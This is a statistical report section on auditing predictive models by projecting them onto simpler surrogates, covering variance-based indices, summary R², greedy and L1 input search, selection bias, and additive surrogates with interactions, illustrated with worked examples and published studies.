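Hart and Gremaud (2018) proved in *An Approximation Theoretic Perspective of Sobol' Indices with Dependent Variables* that the total index for a set of inputs equals the error of the best possible approximation that omits them, whether or not the inputs are correlated. They conclude, as this report does, that any surrogate that omits those inputs has at least this much error.

Correlation does prevent another common use of the indices, dividing the variance among the inputs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that the index of a group of dependent inputs "can no longer be interpreted as the percentage of variance explained" by the group. In the two-input example with normal inputs, the ceiling is 89% for $x_1$ alone and 57% for $x_2$ alone. For the indices to add up to 100%, the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ would have to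 contribute −46%, even though the formula has no interaction. Each ceiling is still correct for its own set of inputs.

An auditor also cannot find the loss from dropping several inputs together by adding up the losses from dropping each one alone. In a five-input linear example from Hart and Gremaud, dropping one input loses 0.9% of the variance and dropping another loses 2.0%, but dropping both loses 42%, because each can partly replace the other.

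An auditor who can query the model can estimate the part of the unexplained variance due to missing inputs without fitting a surrogate. For each case, the auditor keeps the inputs in $S$, draws two independent sets of values for the rest from their distribution given the kept inputs, and runs the model on both. Half the squared difference between the two outputs, averaged over many cases, estimates $\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid X_S)]$. Realistic values are hard to draw when the inputs are correlated.

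### Two surrogates with the same score

An input can matter a great deal to the full model and still add nothing to a surrogate's score. Let the full model be

$$f = 3x_1 + x_2 + 2x_2x_3,$$

with independent standard normal inputs. The three terms are uncorrelated and have variances 9, 1 and 4, so the predictions have variance 14. The table gives the best linear surrogate for several sets of inputs.

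| Inputs kept | Linear surrogate's $R^2$ | Ceiling | Lost to missing inputs | Lost to linear form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 64% | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 71% | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 7% | 36% | 64% | 29% |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 71% | 100% | 0% | 29% |

With only $x_1$ and $x_2$, the linear surrogate is $3x_1 + x_2$, which scores 71%. No other formula in those two inputs can do better, because $2x_2x_3$ averages to zero over the unseen $x_3$ for every value of $x_2$. To improve the score, the auditor needs another input. With all three inputs, the best linear surrogate is the same, but adding the term $2x_2x_3$ raises the score from 71% to 100%.

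The coefficient of $x_3$ in the linear surrogate is exactly zero, even though the model relies on $x_3$. Raising $x_3$ increases the prediction when $x_2$ is positive and reduces it by just as much when $x_2$ is negative, so the effects cancel on average. 29% of the variance involves $x_3$, and an auditor could detect this reliance with two queries, because changing $x_3$ from 0 to 1 at $x_2 = 1$ raises the output by 2.

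The same problem affects a popular way of ranking inputs, by leaving each one out of the surrogate and seeing how far the score falls. *A Unified Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Ordinal, Survival, and Density Regression* (2025) does this for a model of depression levels with five inputs: age, education, income, marital status and sex. Leaving out income lowered the posterior distribution of summary $R^2$ the most. The ranking is credible here because the surrogate with all five inputs already scored highly, so there was little variation left for interactions to explain. In the three-input example, by contrast, leaving $x_3$ out of the linear surrogate would not lower the score.

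### The equivalent for classifiers

For yes-or-no outcomes, Dupuis and Robert replaced squared error with KL divergence. Nott and Leng (2009), in *Bayesian projection approaches to variable selection and exploring model uncertainty*, set out the definition. Let $\delta(S)$ be the average divergence from the full model to its projection onto the inputs in $S$, and let $\delta(\emptyset)$ be the divergence to a model with no inputs, which gives every case the same probability. The relative explanatory power of $S$ is

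$$1 - \frac{\delta(S)}{\delta(\emptyset)}.$$

Like summary $R^2$, the share of explanatory power kept is 0 for a surrogate with no inputs and 1 for one that matches the full model exactly. Suppose the full model gives half the patients an 80% risk and the other half 20%. The surrogate has a single yes-or-no input, which correctly identifies the risk group of five patients in six. The projection gives risks of 70% and 30%. Its divergence from the full model is 0.110, compared with 0.193 for a surrogate with no inputs, which gives every patient a 50% risk. The one-input surrogate therefore keeps 43% of the explanatory power. Its summary $R^2$ on the probabilities is 44%.

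The divergence from the surrogate's probabilities to the flat 50% is 0.082, which equals 0.193 minus 0.110, apart from rounding. Dupuis and Robert showed that projections have this additive property in general, which justifies calling the ratio a share of the full model's explanatory power.

For normal errors with the noise variance held fixed, relative explanatory power is the same as summary $R^2$. If the projection also adjusts the noise variance, the divergence per case becomes $\log(1 + \phi)$, and the surrogate on $x_1$ in the two-input example scores 73% instead of 89%. An auditor who quotes a percentage therefore has to say which measure they used.

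Statisticians have criticised the measure as a rule for choosing models. *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) objects that the threshold is arbitrary and that differences between models are hard to interpret. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (Piironen and Vehtari, 2015) warns that a threshold such as 90% is an unreliable guide to how well the submodel predicts. These objections matter less in an audit, which aims to describe the full model's predictions, although the arbitrary threshold is still a problem.

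A classifier may also have no accurate sparse summary. Hahn and Carvalho adapted their plots to a model that judges the creditworthiness of 1,000 loan applicants in Germany from 48 inputs. No input dominated, and the error grew steadily as they removed inputs. They suggested that about 35 inputs might be enough.

### The scale of the output

Summary $R^2$ can change completely when the auditor switches from log-odds to probabilities. For example, a model might predict the risk of death for a group of patients, half of them young and half old. High blood pressure raises the predicted risk from 0.01% to 1% in the young, and being unconscious raises it from 20% to 80% in the old. In each age group, half the patients have high blood pressure and, independently, half are unconscious. The table shows the best possible $R^2$ for two pairs of inputs.

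| Inputs kept | $R^2$, log-odds | $R^2$, probabilities | Relative explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and blood pressure | 94% | 58% | 68% |
| Age and consciousness | 83% | 99.99% | 99% |

On the log-odds scale, the change from 0.01% to 1% is larger than the change from 20% to 80%, so blood pressure looks more important. On the probability scale, the first change is only 0.99 percentage points and the second is 60, so the other input looks more important. Both scores are correct, so an auditor who reported only one could name either input as the one to keep, depending on the scale.

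Scores based on variance generally change under nonlinear transformations of the output. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) notes that Sobol' indices stay the same only under affine transformations, which multiply the output by one constant and add another. *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias* (2026) treats this as a fault, arguing that taking the logarithm of an outcome doesn't change how much information the predictors carry about it, so a good $R^2$ shouldn't change either.

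Relative explanatory power compares probability distributions, so it doesn't matter whether the software reports a patient's risk as 80% or as log-odds of 1.39. But it isn't the right score for every audit. A model that multiplies a young patient's risk by 100 may deserve attention even if the risk stays small, and that increase would be clearest on the log-odds scale.

### The choice of audit sample

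The variances in these formulas are computed over the audit sample, so the same model can look simple in one sample and complicated in another. In the three-input example, the linear surrogate scores 71% when $x_3$ has a standard deviation of 1. If the auditor picks cases in which the standard deviation is 0.1, the product $2x_2x_3$ hardly varies and the score is 99.6%. With a standard deviation of 3, the score is 22%, although neither the full model nor the surrogate has changed.

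More variation in an input the surrogate handles well raises summary R². If $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 10 and the other inputs keep theirs at 1, the linear surrogate again scores 99.6%, although its errors are as large as they were at 71%. An auditor of the stroke models could raise the score in the same way by adding very young and very old patients, provided the surrogate captures the effect of age. Conversely, an input that is rare in the sample can hardly affect the score.

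Mazo gives an extreme example, the function $\sin(x_1) + x_2x_3$. If $x_1$ takes only the values $-\pi$, 0 and $\pi$, the sine is always zero. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are always 1 and −1, in either order, their product is always −1. The function then returns −1 for every case in the sample, so none of its inputs seems to matter. Summary $R^2$ is undefined because there is no variance to reproduce.

Small samples can inflate R². If the auditor fits and scores a linear surrogate on the same 47 cases, six columns of random numbers will on average reproduce about 13% of the variance in the model's predictions, and 46 columns will reproduce all of it. An auditor who can query the model freely can avoid this by scoring the surrogate on new cases.

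### Why 95% is a convention

In *Defensive Model Expansion for Robust Bayesian Inference*, Linero (2025) says that how closely a surrogate must match the full model depends on its purpose. Prediction might require a summary $R^2$ very close to 1, while a broad scientific conclusion might need less. No theorem makes 95% the cutoff, but Linero offers a rough guide. Above about 0.99 the surrogate is essentially interchangeable with the full model, around 0.95 it is close but imperfect, and at much lower values more complicated structure may matter. He recommends reporting the posterior mean and distribution of summary $R^2$. He considers the lack of a fixed threshold a strength because the analyst must decide what the model is for.

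A summary R² is easier to judge when converted into the model's own units. The typical gap between the surrogate and the full model is $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$ times the standard deviation of the full model's predictions, which is 22% of a standard deviation at an R² of 95% and 10% at 99%. If a stroke model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, a surrogate that scores 95% is typically off by about 0.45, enough to turn a 50% risk into 61%. At 99% the typical gap is 0.2, which turns 50% into 55%. A doctor who wants to know roughly what drives the model could accept either surrogate, but a hospital that uses a 55% risk cutoff to choose treatments could not rely on the 95% surrogate to sort patients.

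## How the inputs to keep are chosen

Projection finds the best weights for a given list of inputs, but the auditor must first choose the list. A model with 25 inputs has 53,130 possible lists of five and more than 33 million lists of any length. *Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) points out that even for linear formulas, finding the list of a given length with the highest $R^2$ is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. Software therefore searches only a small part of the possible lists.

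### Adding one input at a time

Forward search builds the list step by step:

1. Start with a surrogate that has a constant and no inputs.
2. Try adding each remaining input on its own, project the full model onto each of these candidates, and keep the one with the smallest KL divergence from the full model.
3. Repeat until the surrogate contains every input or reaches a size limit.

The order in which the inputs enter is the *solution path*. With $p$ inputs, the first round takes $p$ projections, the next takes $p-1$, and so on. Including the surrogate with no inputs, the total is

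$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2} + 1,$$

which is 326 for 25 inputs and 5,051 for 100. Backward search starts with all the inputs and removes them one at a time. McLatchie and colleagues prefer forward search because it begins with the cheapest projections and can stop early.

L1 search, also called lasso search, is faster. It fits one surrogate to the full model's average predictions, with a penalty on the size of the weights:

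$$\min_{\beta} \; D(\beta) + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|,$$

where $D(\beta)$ is the divergence from the full model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When $\lambda$ is very large, every weight is zero. As the software lowers $\lambda$, the weights become non-zero one after another, and this gives the order of the inputs.

The penalty also distorts the weights. Let the full model be $2x_1 + x_2$, with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, and let $D$ be half the mean squared gap. The penalised weights are $2 - \lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$, or zero where these are negative. Just before $x_2$ enters, at $\lambda = 1$, the surrogate is $x_1$, with a summary $R^2$ of 60%. Without the penalty, the surrogate using only $x_1$ would be $2x_1$, with a summary $R^2$ of 80%. Piironen and colleagues therefore use the penalty only to order the inputs, then project again with no penalty, or with a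 very small one for numerical stability.

Computing the whole L1 path reportedly often takes about as long as fitting one ordinary surrogate. But McLatchie and colleagues find that forward search often gets close to the full model's performance with fewer inputs, and that L1 search is liable to fail when inputs come in highly correlated blocks. They also say L1 results vary more from one dataset to another, although in one of their examples the L1 order was slightly more stable when they left out single cases. With more than about 40 inputs, they suggest using L1 search to find a rough upper limit on the surrogate's size, then running forward search up to that limit.

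The projpred package offers both searches and accepts full models built with other software. Version 2.10.0, described in Stan's manual *Projection Predictive Feature Selection* (2025), has one function that runs a search once and another that cross-validates it. If an L1 search selects the product of two inputs before the inputs themselves, the package moves the inputs ahead of the product.

### When the search works and when it fails

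Forward search never reconsiders a choice, which makes it what computer scientists call a greedy algorithm. Das and Kempe proved how far its $R^2$ can fall below the best possible for a linear surrogate with the same number of inputs. Their bound depends on the *submodularity ratio*,

$$\gamma = \min_{L,\,S} \; \frac{\sum_{j \in S} \left( R^2_{L \cup \{j\}} - R^2_L \right)}{R^2_{L \cup S} - R^2_L},$$

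where $L$ is a set of inputs already in the surrogate and $S$ is a set of up to $k$ others. The numerator adds up what the inputs in $S$ contribute one at a time, and the denominator is what they contribute together. If forward search selects $k$ inputs, its $R^2$ is at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ times the highest $R^2$ that any $k$ inputs can reach. That is 63% of the best when $\gamma = 1$ and 39% when $\gamma = 0.5$.

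The ratio $\gamma$ is hard to compute, but it is never smaller than the smallest eigenvalue found across the correlation matrices of all sets of $2k$ inputs. This gives a guarantee that an auditor can sometimes check, but it is often weak. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalue is at most 0.1, so the guarantee is at most 10% of the best $R^2$. In practice greedy search usually does much better. Das and Kempe found that $\gamma$ was considerably larger than the eigenvalues in their datasets, which helps to explain why greedy search often works well even when inputs are nearly redundant. The search can take either of two inputs that carry the same information, but it can do poorly when two inputs are useful only together.

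The simplest such case is $f = x_2x_3$, with independent standard normal inputs. Neither input alone reproduces any of the variance, whatever form the surrogate takes, but the two together reproduce all of it if the surrogate can multiply them. The ratio is $(0 + 0)/1 = 0$, so there is no guarantee. If the model is $0.3x_1 + x_2x_3$, forward search takes $x_1$ first and scores 8%, although $x_2$ and $x_3$ together would score 92%. Adding either $x_2$ or $x_3$ next does not raise the score, so an auditor who stops when the score levels off will report that the model depends mainly on $x_1$.

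One remedy is to add pairwise products of the inputs as candidates in the search. With 25 inputs there are 300 pairs, which makes 325 candidates, and a full forward search then requires 52,976 projections.

Greedy search can also fail on a linear model. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (2016) gives an example with three inputs, one version of which is the model $f = 10x_2 - 9.95x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.995. The model depends on the small difference between two almost identical inputs, as a medical model might depend on the change between two blood pressure readings. A third input, $x_3$, isn't in the formula but has a correlation of 0.2 with the model's output.

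| Inputs in the surrogate | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0% |
| $x_2$ | 1% |
| $x_3$ | 4% |
| $x_3$, $x_2$ (forward search) | 4.9% |
| $x_1$, $x_2$ (best pair) | 100% |

Forward search would reach 100% at the third step, but an auditor limited to two inputs would stop before then. As the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$ shrinks, the greedy score for two inputs approaches zero, while the best pair still scores 100%.

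A fit to all the inputs at once would reveal this pair. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) starts its forward search from such a fit, a ridge regression, which penalises squared weights. With a light enough penalty, this regression would give $x_1$ and $x_2$ large weights. It wouldn't reveal the product $x_2x_3$, because the best linear weights for both inputs are zero. After the forward search, a backward pass removes inputs that have become unnecessary. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the forward search includes every member of the smallest set of inputs that determines the average outcome.

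### Why the best-looking list is usually too good

Forward search gives an order but doesn't say where to stop. Plotting the divergence against the number of inputs sometimes shows a bend where further inputs add little, but McLatchie and colleagues find that these bends are usually too soft to guide a decision. Statisticians who want a small model for prediction therefore test each surrogate on outcomes. Their usual score is the expected log predictive density (elpd), which they estimate by leaving out one case at a time:

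$$\mathrm{elpd} \approx \sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i}).$$

Here $p(y_i \mid y_{-i})$ is the probability, or probability density, that the model assigns to the outcome of case $i$ when fitted only to the other cases.

A search that compares many models makes the winner look better than it is. Piironen and Vehtari write each estimate as the model's true performance plus an error. The errors may average zero over all the models, but the model with the highest estimate probably has a positive error. For example, if 20 models predict equally well and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3, the highest estimate will on average be about 5.6 too high. Forward search selects the highest estimate at every step, so the optimism accumulates.

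Data on body fat from 251 people show the effect. Measuring body fat directly involves weighing a person under water, so the aim is to predict it from 13 cheaper measurements, such as height, weight and the circumference of the abdomen. McLatchie and colleagues searched with all the data and then estimated the elpd of each submodel along the path. Submodels with more than about five inputs seemed to predict better than the full model with 13, in some cases by more than one standard error. On a plot, the submodels' curve rises above the full model's line and then returns to it. They call this a "bulge" and treat it as a warning that the search has fitted noise.

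The remedy is to cross-validate the search as well as the submodels. The analyst divides the data into, say, ten parts, leaves out each part in turn, repeats the whole search on the rest, and scores the resulting submodels on the part left out. For 25 inputs this takes 3,260 projections instead of 326. Piironen and colleagues strongly advise against searching once on all the data and cross-validating only the resulting submodels. McLatchie and colleagues allow this single search as a first check. If they see a bulge, they repeat the search within the cross-validation, but only up to the size at which the bulge peaks.

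In *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, McLatchie and Vehtari (2023) propose a correction that takes less computation because it avoids repeating the search for every part of the data. They estimate how high the best of several noisy scores would be by chance, much as in the example with 20 models, and use this estimate to correct the best score. Their experiments include forward search.

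Projection also reduces the problem, because the search compares surrogates with the full model's predictions instead of with noisy outcomes. Piironen and Vehtari simulated data with 100 inputs, 15 of them relevant. With 100 observations, forward search guided by cross-validation scores chose models that predicted about as badly as a model with no inputs, or worse. Projection came very close to the full model's predictive performance with about 10 to 15 inputs.

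Pavone, Piironen and colleagues (2020) found a similar contrast in *Using reference models in variable selection* after adding random inputs to the body-fat data to bring the total to 100. Ordinary stepwise regression selected 23 inputs, 15 of them random, while projection selected two, neither of them random. The methods also used different full models and fitted them differently, so the contrast isn't due to projection alone. When the researchers kept stepwise regression but replaced the outcomes with a good model's predictions, it selected an average of 25 random inputs across resampled datasets, down from 48.

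### Two rules for stopping

Let $\hat u_*$ be the estimated elpd of the full model, $\hat u_k$ that of the submodel with $k$ inputs, and $s_k$ the standard error of the difference between them. McLatchie and colleagues give two rules:

- **One standard error:** choose the smallest $k$ for which $\hat u_k + s_k \geq \hat u_*$.
- **A difference of 4:** choose the smallest $k$ for which $\hat u_k - \hat u_* \geq -4$.

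The elpd is a sum over cases, so a difference of 4 among 251 people means the full model gives each person's outcome a probability about 1.6% higher on average than the submodel does. McLatchie and colleagues say that the difference-of-4 rule gave more stable choices and better predictions in their experience, though sometimes with more inputs, but they don't show those results. Another drawback of the one-standard-error rule is that it may rule out every size short of the full list if every submodel is clearly worse than the full model. Piironen and colleagues suggest comparing with the best submodel instead, which tends to keep more inputs.

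Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026) question in *To select or not to select* whether a model needs to be made smaller at all. They argue that overfitting often comes from the prior, the assumptions about the weights before seeing the data. Suppose each weight has an independent normal prior with variance 1, the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. With five inputs, this prior implies that the model should explain about 83% of the variance in the outcome. With 30 inputs, the figure rises to about 97%, although nobody has learned anything new about the outcome. Riha and colleagues recommend priors that keep this figure stable as the number of inputs grows. One example is the R2D2 prior, which gave the well-calibrated projections in the simulations by McLatchie and colleagues.

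One paper tested how the prior affects forward search, using 50 inputs, 15 of them relevant, and 100 or 200 observations. With independent normal priors, predictions on new data got worse as the search added inputs. With the R2D2 prior, including all 50 did no harm. The paper concludes that when a smaller model predicts better, the larger model may have had a poor prior.

This weakens the case for selecting inputs to improve predictions, but an auditor selects inputs to describe an existing model. Riha and colleagues themselves recommend projection when the aim is to cut costs or explain a model. Their argument is still a reason not to treat the dropped inputs as useless, because they may improve the full model's predictions.

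### When the auditor can query the model freely

A stroke model that always returns the same log-odds for the same patient has no noise in its output. If the auditor can also query it without limit, much of the procedure for deciding when to stop is unnecessary.

The elpd rules do not suit an audit, because they measure how well a surrogate predicts outcomes. Dropping an input that the full model uses by mistake can improve the elpd, so an auditor who follows either rule could miss a mistake that they should report.

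The rules still fail if the auditor replaces real outcomes with ones simulated from the full model's probabilities. Suppose a surrogate gives patients a 52% risk where the full model gives 50%. The divergence is only 0.0008 per patient, but over 5,000 simulated patients it adds up to the threshold of 4. The standard error grows more slowly than the difference, so with enough queries every inexact surrogate fails both rules. The auditor has to decide how much error is acceptable, for instance by setting a minimum summary $R^2$.

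Even without noise, the search can still make the surrogate look more accurate than it is, because some inputs correlate with the predictions by chance in a small audit sample. With 47 cases and 100 unrelated inputs, the best single input typically reproduces about 15% of the variance in the predictions, compared with about 2% for an input picked at random. With 7,686 cases, as in the stroke audit, the best input typically reproduces about 0.1%. Scoring the surrogate on new cases also removes this bias. Cross-validating the search is useful only when realistic cases are scarce or queries are expensive.

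Unlimited queries don't fix the failures of greedy search. The scores of zero for $x_2$ and $x_3$ in the product example are exact, so a larger sample wouldn't change them. Trying more combinations of inputs does help, and it takes little computation when there is only one function to project. A model with 25 inputs has 68,405 combinations of one to five inputs, and a computer can fit a linear surrogate to each one. This would find the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the linear example. In the product example, the surrogates also have to include products of inputs.

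### The shortest list and the complete list

A search for the shortest adequate list leaves out inputs that others can stand in for, even if the model uses them. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The model relies equally on both, but a surrogate with $x_1$ alone explains 95% of the variance in $f$. If $x_2$ is an applicant's sex, a list that contains only $x_1$ would mislead a regulator who asks whether the model uses sex.

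McLatchie and colleagues tested projection on a larger problem of this kind, with 500 observations of 100 inputs in blocks of five. Inputs in the same block had a correlation of 0.9, and different blocks were uncorrelated. Only the first three blocks affected the outcome, with weights in the ratio 4:2:1. The researchers expected the selected submodel to need only one or two inputs from each of these three blocks. When they plotted the similarity between the inputs' predictions, the blocks of five were clearly visible.

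We can calculate from the design what an audit of the true formula would find. One input from each relevant block reproduces 92% of the variance, and a second input from the block with the largest weights raises this to 95.7%. An auditor who required 95% would therefore report four inputs, although the formula uses 15. Forward search works correctly here, finding such a list in four steps. The list omits the other 11 inputs because it needs only enough inputs to reach 95%.

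In another simulation by McLatchie and colleagues, 50 inputs each contributed a little to the outcome and together explained half its variance. The inputs had correlations of 0.1 with each other, and there were 500 observations. The order in which inputs entered differed between parts of the data, and the cross-validated scores jumped up and down as inputs were added. They fitted a smooth rising curve through the scores and applied the difference-of-4 rule, which kept 30 inputs. They describe this as a saturation point. But if the weights are all equal, the 20 dropped inputs matter to the outcome as much as the 30 kept. Any 30 inputs would then reproduce 91% of the variance in the true formula, and it would take 38 to reach 95%.

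Pavone and colleagues call these two aims *minimal subset selection* and *complete selection*. Complete selection means finding every input that carries information about the outcome. They adapted projection to this aim by repeating it. After finding a minimal list, they removed its inputs from the candidates and searched again, until a surrogate with no inputs did about as well as any surrogate built from the remaining candidates.

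In simulations with 1,000 inputs, 100 of them relevant, the repeated search selected few irrelevant inputs, but it missed many relevant ones when the data were scarce and the correlations weak. On the body-fat data with added random inputs, methods designed for complete selection did better than the repeated search. The best of them used the local false discovery rate, which is the estimated probability that an input is irrelevant, given its observed correlation with the outcome.

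An audit of reliance needs a complete list of the inputs the model itself uses. Repeating the projection on the model $x_1 + x_2$ would find $x_1$ in one round and $x_2$ in the next, but it could also find an input that the model ignores, if that input correlates with $x_1$. Complete selection, as statisticians define it, therefore gives an auditor candidates, which the auditor has to confirm by changing each input on its own. The auditor should also check the unselected inputs this way, because a search can miss inputs that act only through a product.

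### Many lists with nearly the same score

The shortest list of inputs is often one of many possible choices. Pavone and colleagues repeated their search on 100 random resamples of the body-fat data. Projection always kept the abdomen measurement, but the other inputs varied. The most common list, abdomen and weight, appeared in 39% of the resamples. Abdomen with wrist and abdomen with height each appeared in 10%. Stepwise regression was far less stable, and its most common list appeared in only 4%.

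Kowal (2021), in *Bayesian subset selection and variable importance for interpretable prediction and classification*, objects to reporting a single list of inputs. He also criticises forward and L1 searches because each follows one narrow path and can miss equally good lists. Like projection, his method fits linear surrogates to the full model's predictions, but it explores many more lists by using a branch-and-bound algorithm, which saves time by skipping groups of lists that cannot contain a good one. He then collects the *acceptable family*, all the lists found whose predictive accuracy is close to the best, allowing for the full model's uncertainty.

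On a large dataset about children's education, with highly correlated inputs, the family contained more than 200 lists. Kowal summarises it by its smallest list and by how often each input, or pair of inputs, appears. An input that appears in every list has no good substitute, while one that appears in only some can be replaced.

Reporting a single list can hide many equally good alternatives. In the example with correlated blocks, exactly 250 lists of four inputs reach 95%, all with the same score. None of the 15 relevant inputs appears in every list. Each input in the block with the largest weights appears in 40% of the lists, each input in the other two relevant blocks appears in 20%, and the 85 irrelevant inputs never appear. With 50 equally weighted inputs, there are about 47 trillion equally good lists of 30.

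If listing the whole family is impractical, McLatchie and colleagues offer a simpler way to show the alternatives. They fit a separate surrogate on each input alone and group the inputs whose surrogates make similar predictions. In data on 395 Portuguese school students, this showed that weekday and weekend drinking could probably replace each other as predictors of grades. An auditor who reports keeping one of them should also name the other.

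## Curves, interactions and local surrogates

A linear surrogate can score poorly even when it includes every input the full model uses. It gives each input a single weight, so it can't reproduce a risk that falls until middle age and then rises, or an effect of blood pressure that differs between young and old patients. To improve the fit, the auditor has to add curves and interactions to the surrogate, or fit it to a smaller region of the inputs.

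Woody and colleagues combine these remedies in a loop:

1. Choose a class of surrogates and an audit sample, and project the full model onto that class.
2. Compute summary $R^2$ and, if the errors are normal, $\phi$.
3. Subtract the surrogate's predictions from the full model's, and fit a small decision tree that predicts these residuals from the inputs.
4. If the score is high enough and the tree finds no large pattern, stop. Otherwise enlarge the class or narrow the region, with the tree as a guide, and go back to step 1.

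The loop can also end in failure, if every surrogate that is simple enough to read is too far from the full model.

The tree splits the cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a house lies north of a certain latitude, and gives the average residual in each group. If it splits on one input and then on another directly below, the two inputs may interact. If the full model returns one fixed prediction per case, each residual comes entirely from a difference between the full model and the surrogate, whereas residuals in an ordinary regression also contain a lot of noise. A tree grown on a few hundred cases can still find patterns that exist only in that sample, so an auditor should check them on new cases.

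After fitting the full model, the analyst uses the outcomes only to compute $\phi$, not to fit surrogates. Woody and colleagues therefore argue that the uncertainty estimates stay valid no matter how many surrogates the analyst tries. But the analyst can still choose the surrogate with the most convenient result, so an audit should also report the rejected surrogates' scores.

### From weights to curves

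The usual next step after a linear surrogate is an *additive surrogate*,

$$g(x) = \alpha + \sum_j h_j(x_j),$$

which has a smooth curve $h_j$ for each input instead of a straight line. Each curve is a weighted sum of simple fixed shapes, so the projection is still a regression on the full model's predictions. To keep the curves from following every small bump, the fit includes a penalty on curvature:

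$$\sum_i (f_i - g_i)^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \int h_j''(t)^2\, dt.$$

A very large $\lambda_j$ makes the curve a straight line. Woody and colleagues choose the $\lambda_j$ values by cross-validation on the full model's predictions. They then project each posterior draw with the same settings, which gives an uncertainty band around each curve.

They first tried this on simulated data from a function with two inputs,

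$$f(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x_1 - 2x_2}} + \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_1 + 4x_2}}.$$

The full model was a Gaussian process, a flexible Bayesian model that assumes similar inputs give similar outcomes. It was fitted to 2,500 noisy observations on a grid. A linear surrogate had a summary $R^2$ of 75.9%, and an additive one had 82.4%.

The curves recovered about a quarter of what the straight lines had missed. They could not recover much more, because an additive surrogate gives $x_1$ the same effect at every value of $x_2$, and in the true function that effect depends on $x_2$. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 adds 0.61 to the true function's output when $x_2$ is 0, but only 0.02 when $x_2$ is 2.

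Someone who looked only at $\phi$ might have stopped at the linear surrogate, which widened the prediction intervals by 7.6%, compared with 5.7% for the additive surrogate. Both figures are low because the noise in this simulation had a larger variance than the predictions.

### Finding the missing interaction

A *partially additive surrogate* replaces two of the curves with a surface $h_{kl}(x_k, x_l)$, which lets the effect of one input depend on the other. Woody and colleagues tested whether their method could find the right pair of inputs. They simulated 400 observations of six inputs from

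$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x_1x_2}} + \left(\frac{x_3}{3}\right)^3,$$

and again fitted a Gaussian process. The inputs $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_6$ have no effect but correlate with the others. An additive surrogate scored 61%. The researchers then tried a surface for each of the 15 possible pairs. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the pair, the score rose to about 96%, by far the largest gain. When they repeated the simulation 1,000 times, this pair gave the largest gain in 98.9% of the repetitions.

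That success rate is evidence for trying every pair, not for the residual tree. A tree can miss a pure interaction for the same reason that forward search can. Suppose the residual is $x_2x_3$, with independent inputs centred on zero. Splitting on $x_2$ leaves an average residual of zero on both sides, so the split shows no benefit when a tree-growing algorithm evaluates one split at a time.

Trying every pair becomes slow with many inputs, because 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs. Woody and colleagues warn that their search may break down beyond about 100 inputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (Hu, Nair and colleagues, 2023) describes a faster way to screen pairs, a 2013 algorithm called FAST. For each pair, FAST cuts both inputs' ranges in two, making four boxes, and measures how much of the residual a constant in each box explains. If the residual is the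 product of two independent standard normal inputs, cutting both at zero explains 41% of its variance, so the pair would stand out. The auditor then needs to fit surfaces only for the most promising pairs.

The projpred package can also project onto curves, following *Projection Predictive Inference for Generalized Linear and Additive Multilevel Models* (Catalina, Bürkner and Vehtari, 2020). Its forward search adds one *term* at a time. A term may be a whole curve or a set of baselines, one for each member of a group, such as the months of the year. Catalina and colleagues applied the search to a nine-term model of daily bicycle rentals. It kept five terms: curves for temperature, humidity and wind speed, and baselines for season and month.

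To save time, the search tests an interaction only after both inputs have entered separately. This is a sensible default for most statistical models but risky in an audit, because a search that stops early may never test a pair like $x_2$ and $x_3$ together.

Even an exhaustive search finds only the interactions that the full model has learned. Linero fitted a flexible model of self-rated health to two samples from a US medical survey. The model adds regression trees to a linear regression and uses them only as far as the data require. When the sample had 1,000 people, a linear surrogate had a summary $R^2$ very close to 100%. A sample of 8,000 gave the model enough evidence to depart from linearity, so the linear surrogate matched it less closely, and adding curves and interactions improved the match.

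### House prices in California

Woody and colleagues applied the whole procedure to California house prices, using 2011 survey data on census tracts (small areas defined for the census). The full model was a Gaussian process that predicts the logarithm of a tract's median house value from five inputs: median household income, population, median number of rooms, longitude and latitude. Its ordinary $R^2$ was 83%.

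| Surrogate | Summary $R^2$ | $\phi$ | What the reader has to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 66% | 57% | Five weights |
| Additive | 76% | 40% | Five curves |
| Additive, with a longitude–latitude surface | 81% | 35% | Three curves and a map |

The linear surrogate left a third of the variance in the predictions unexplained. The researchers also fitted an ordinary linear regression directly to the house values. Compared with that regression's weights, the projected weights were generally closer to zero, and their intervals were about 30% narrower on average. The researchers attribute the narrower intervals to the full model's fitted values varying less than the raw house values. In the crime data, the projected intervals had been wider than the refitted ones, so neither pattern is a general rule.

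Replacing the straight lines with curves raised the score by ten percentage points. A tree fitted to the residuals split on longitude and latitude near the top. This makes sense because an additive surrogate has to apply the same east–west price pattern at every latitude, while California's expensive coast runs diagonally. The researchers compared every pair among four of the inputs, leaving out population because it hardly appeared in the tree. Pairing longitude with latitude improved the score by far the most, raising it to 81%.

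They then tried adding an interaction between income and either longitude or latitude, but neither clearly improved the score. A three-way surface for longitude, latitude and income improved it noticeably, but they rejected this surrogate because it would have been much harder to interpret for a relatively small gain. They reported the surrogate with three curves and a map instead.

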